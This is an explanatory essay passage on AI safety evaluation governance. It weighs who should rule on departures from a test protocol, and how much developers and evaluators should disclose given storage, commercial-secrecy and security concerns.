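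A regulator may face political pressure even though it sells neither the model nor the test. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that government agencies or licensed third parties run mandatory tests. Under the proposal, the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities exceeded certain limits without matching safeguards. Licensing could make evaluators more willing to disclose departures if they would lose their licence for hiding one. However, an agency that ran the tests itself would have the same conflict of interest as any evaluator judging its own mistakes.

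Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a test that changes partway through still has to meet requirements on validity and reproducibility. Developers that sign the Code also have to update the safety report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A fault that raised the worst case from 16 to 22, with a pass mark of 20, would presumably count. But the developer has to recognise the problem first, so the regulator still depends on the developer's records and honesty.

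All four have conflicts of interest, but they don't all need to decide the same things. The evaluator could rule on departures that cannot change the decision, as long as it keeps records detailed enough for someone else to overrule it. If a departure's worst-case effect would move the result across the pass mark, an auditor or regulator that did not run the test should decide.

### How much to disclose

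The case for disclosing every departure is that people can disagree about which ones matter. If an evaluator reports only the departures it considers important, readers have to trust that judgment because they can't check it. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that abused such trust, including Merck, which hid worrying data about its drug Vioxx for years before the drug left the market. A public summary can also mislead unintentionally. KSL reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

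The first objection is that full transcripts take up storage, and people or software have to read them. The International Network recognises that outside evaluators may lack resources, and doesn't say which of its practices they should put first. A change log and a saved configuration for each run are probably the best place to start, because they take very little work or storage and often show how many runs a departure affected. Transcripts come next, since a team can postpone reading them but can't recover them once they're deleted. A long list of trivial departures can also hide a serious one, so evaluators could put the departures that might change the decision in the main report and the rest in an appendix.

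Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing what is speeding up Anthropic's development would reveal sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument for withholding research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that a scorer changed or that ten runs are missing, since neither fact would help a competitor build a better model.

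Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A transcript of a successful cyberattack could teach someone to repeat it, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that party.

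The statement should give the number of runs a departure affected, the likely direction of the error and the worst-case score. For example, a third party could confirm that two failed tasks ran with half the planned tokens, that the worst-case score is 16, and that the pass mark was set at 20 before the test began. These details let readers check the conclusion without revealing how the attacks worked. Readers could not check it if the statement said only that the third party had reviewed the departures and had no concerns.
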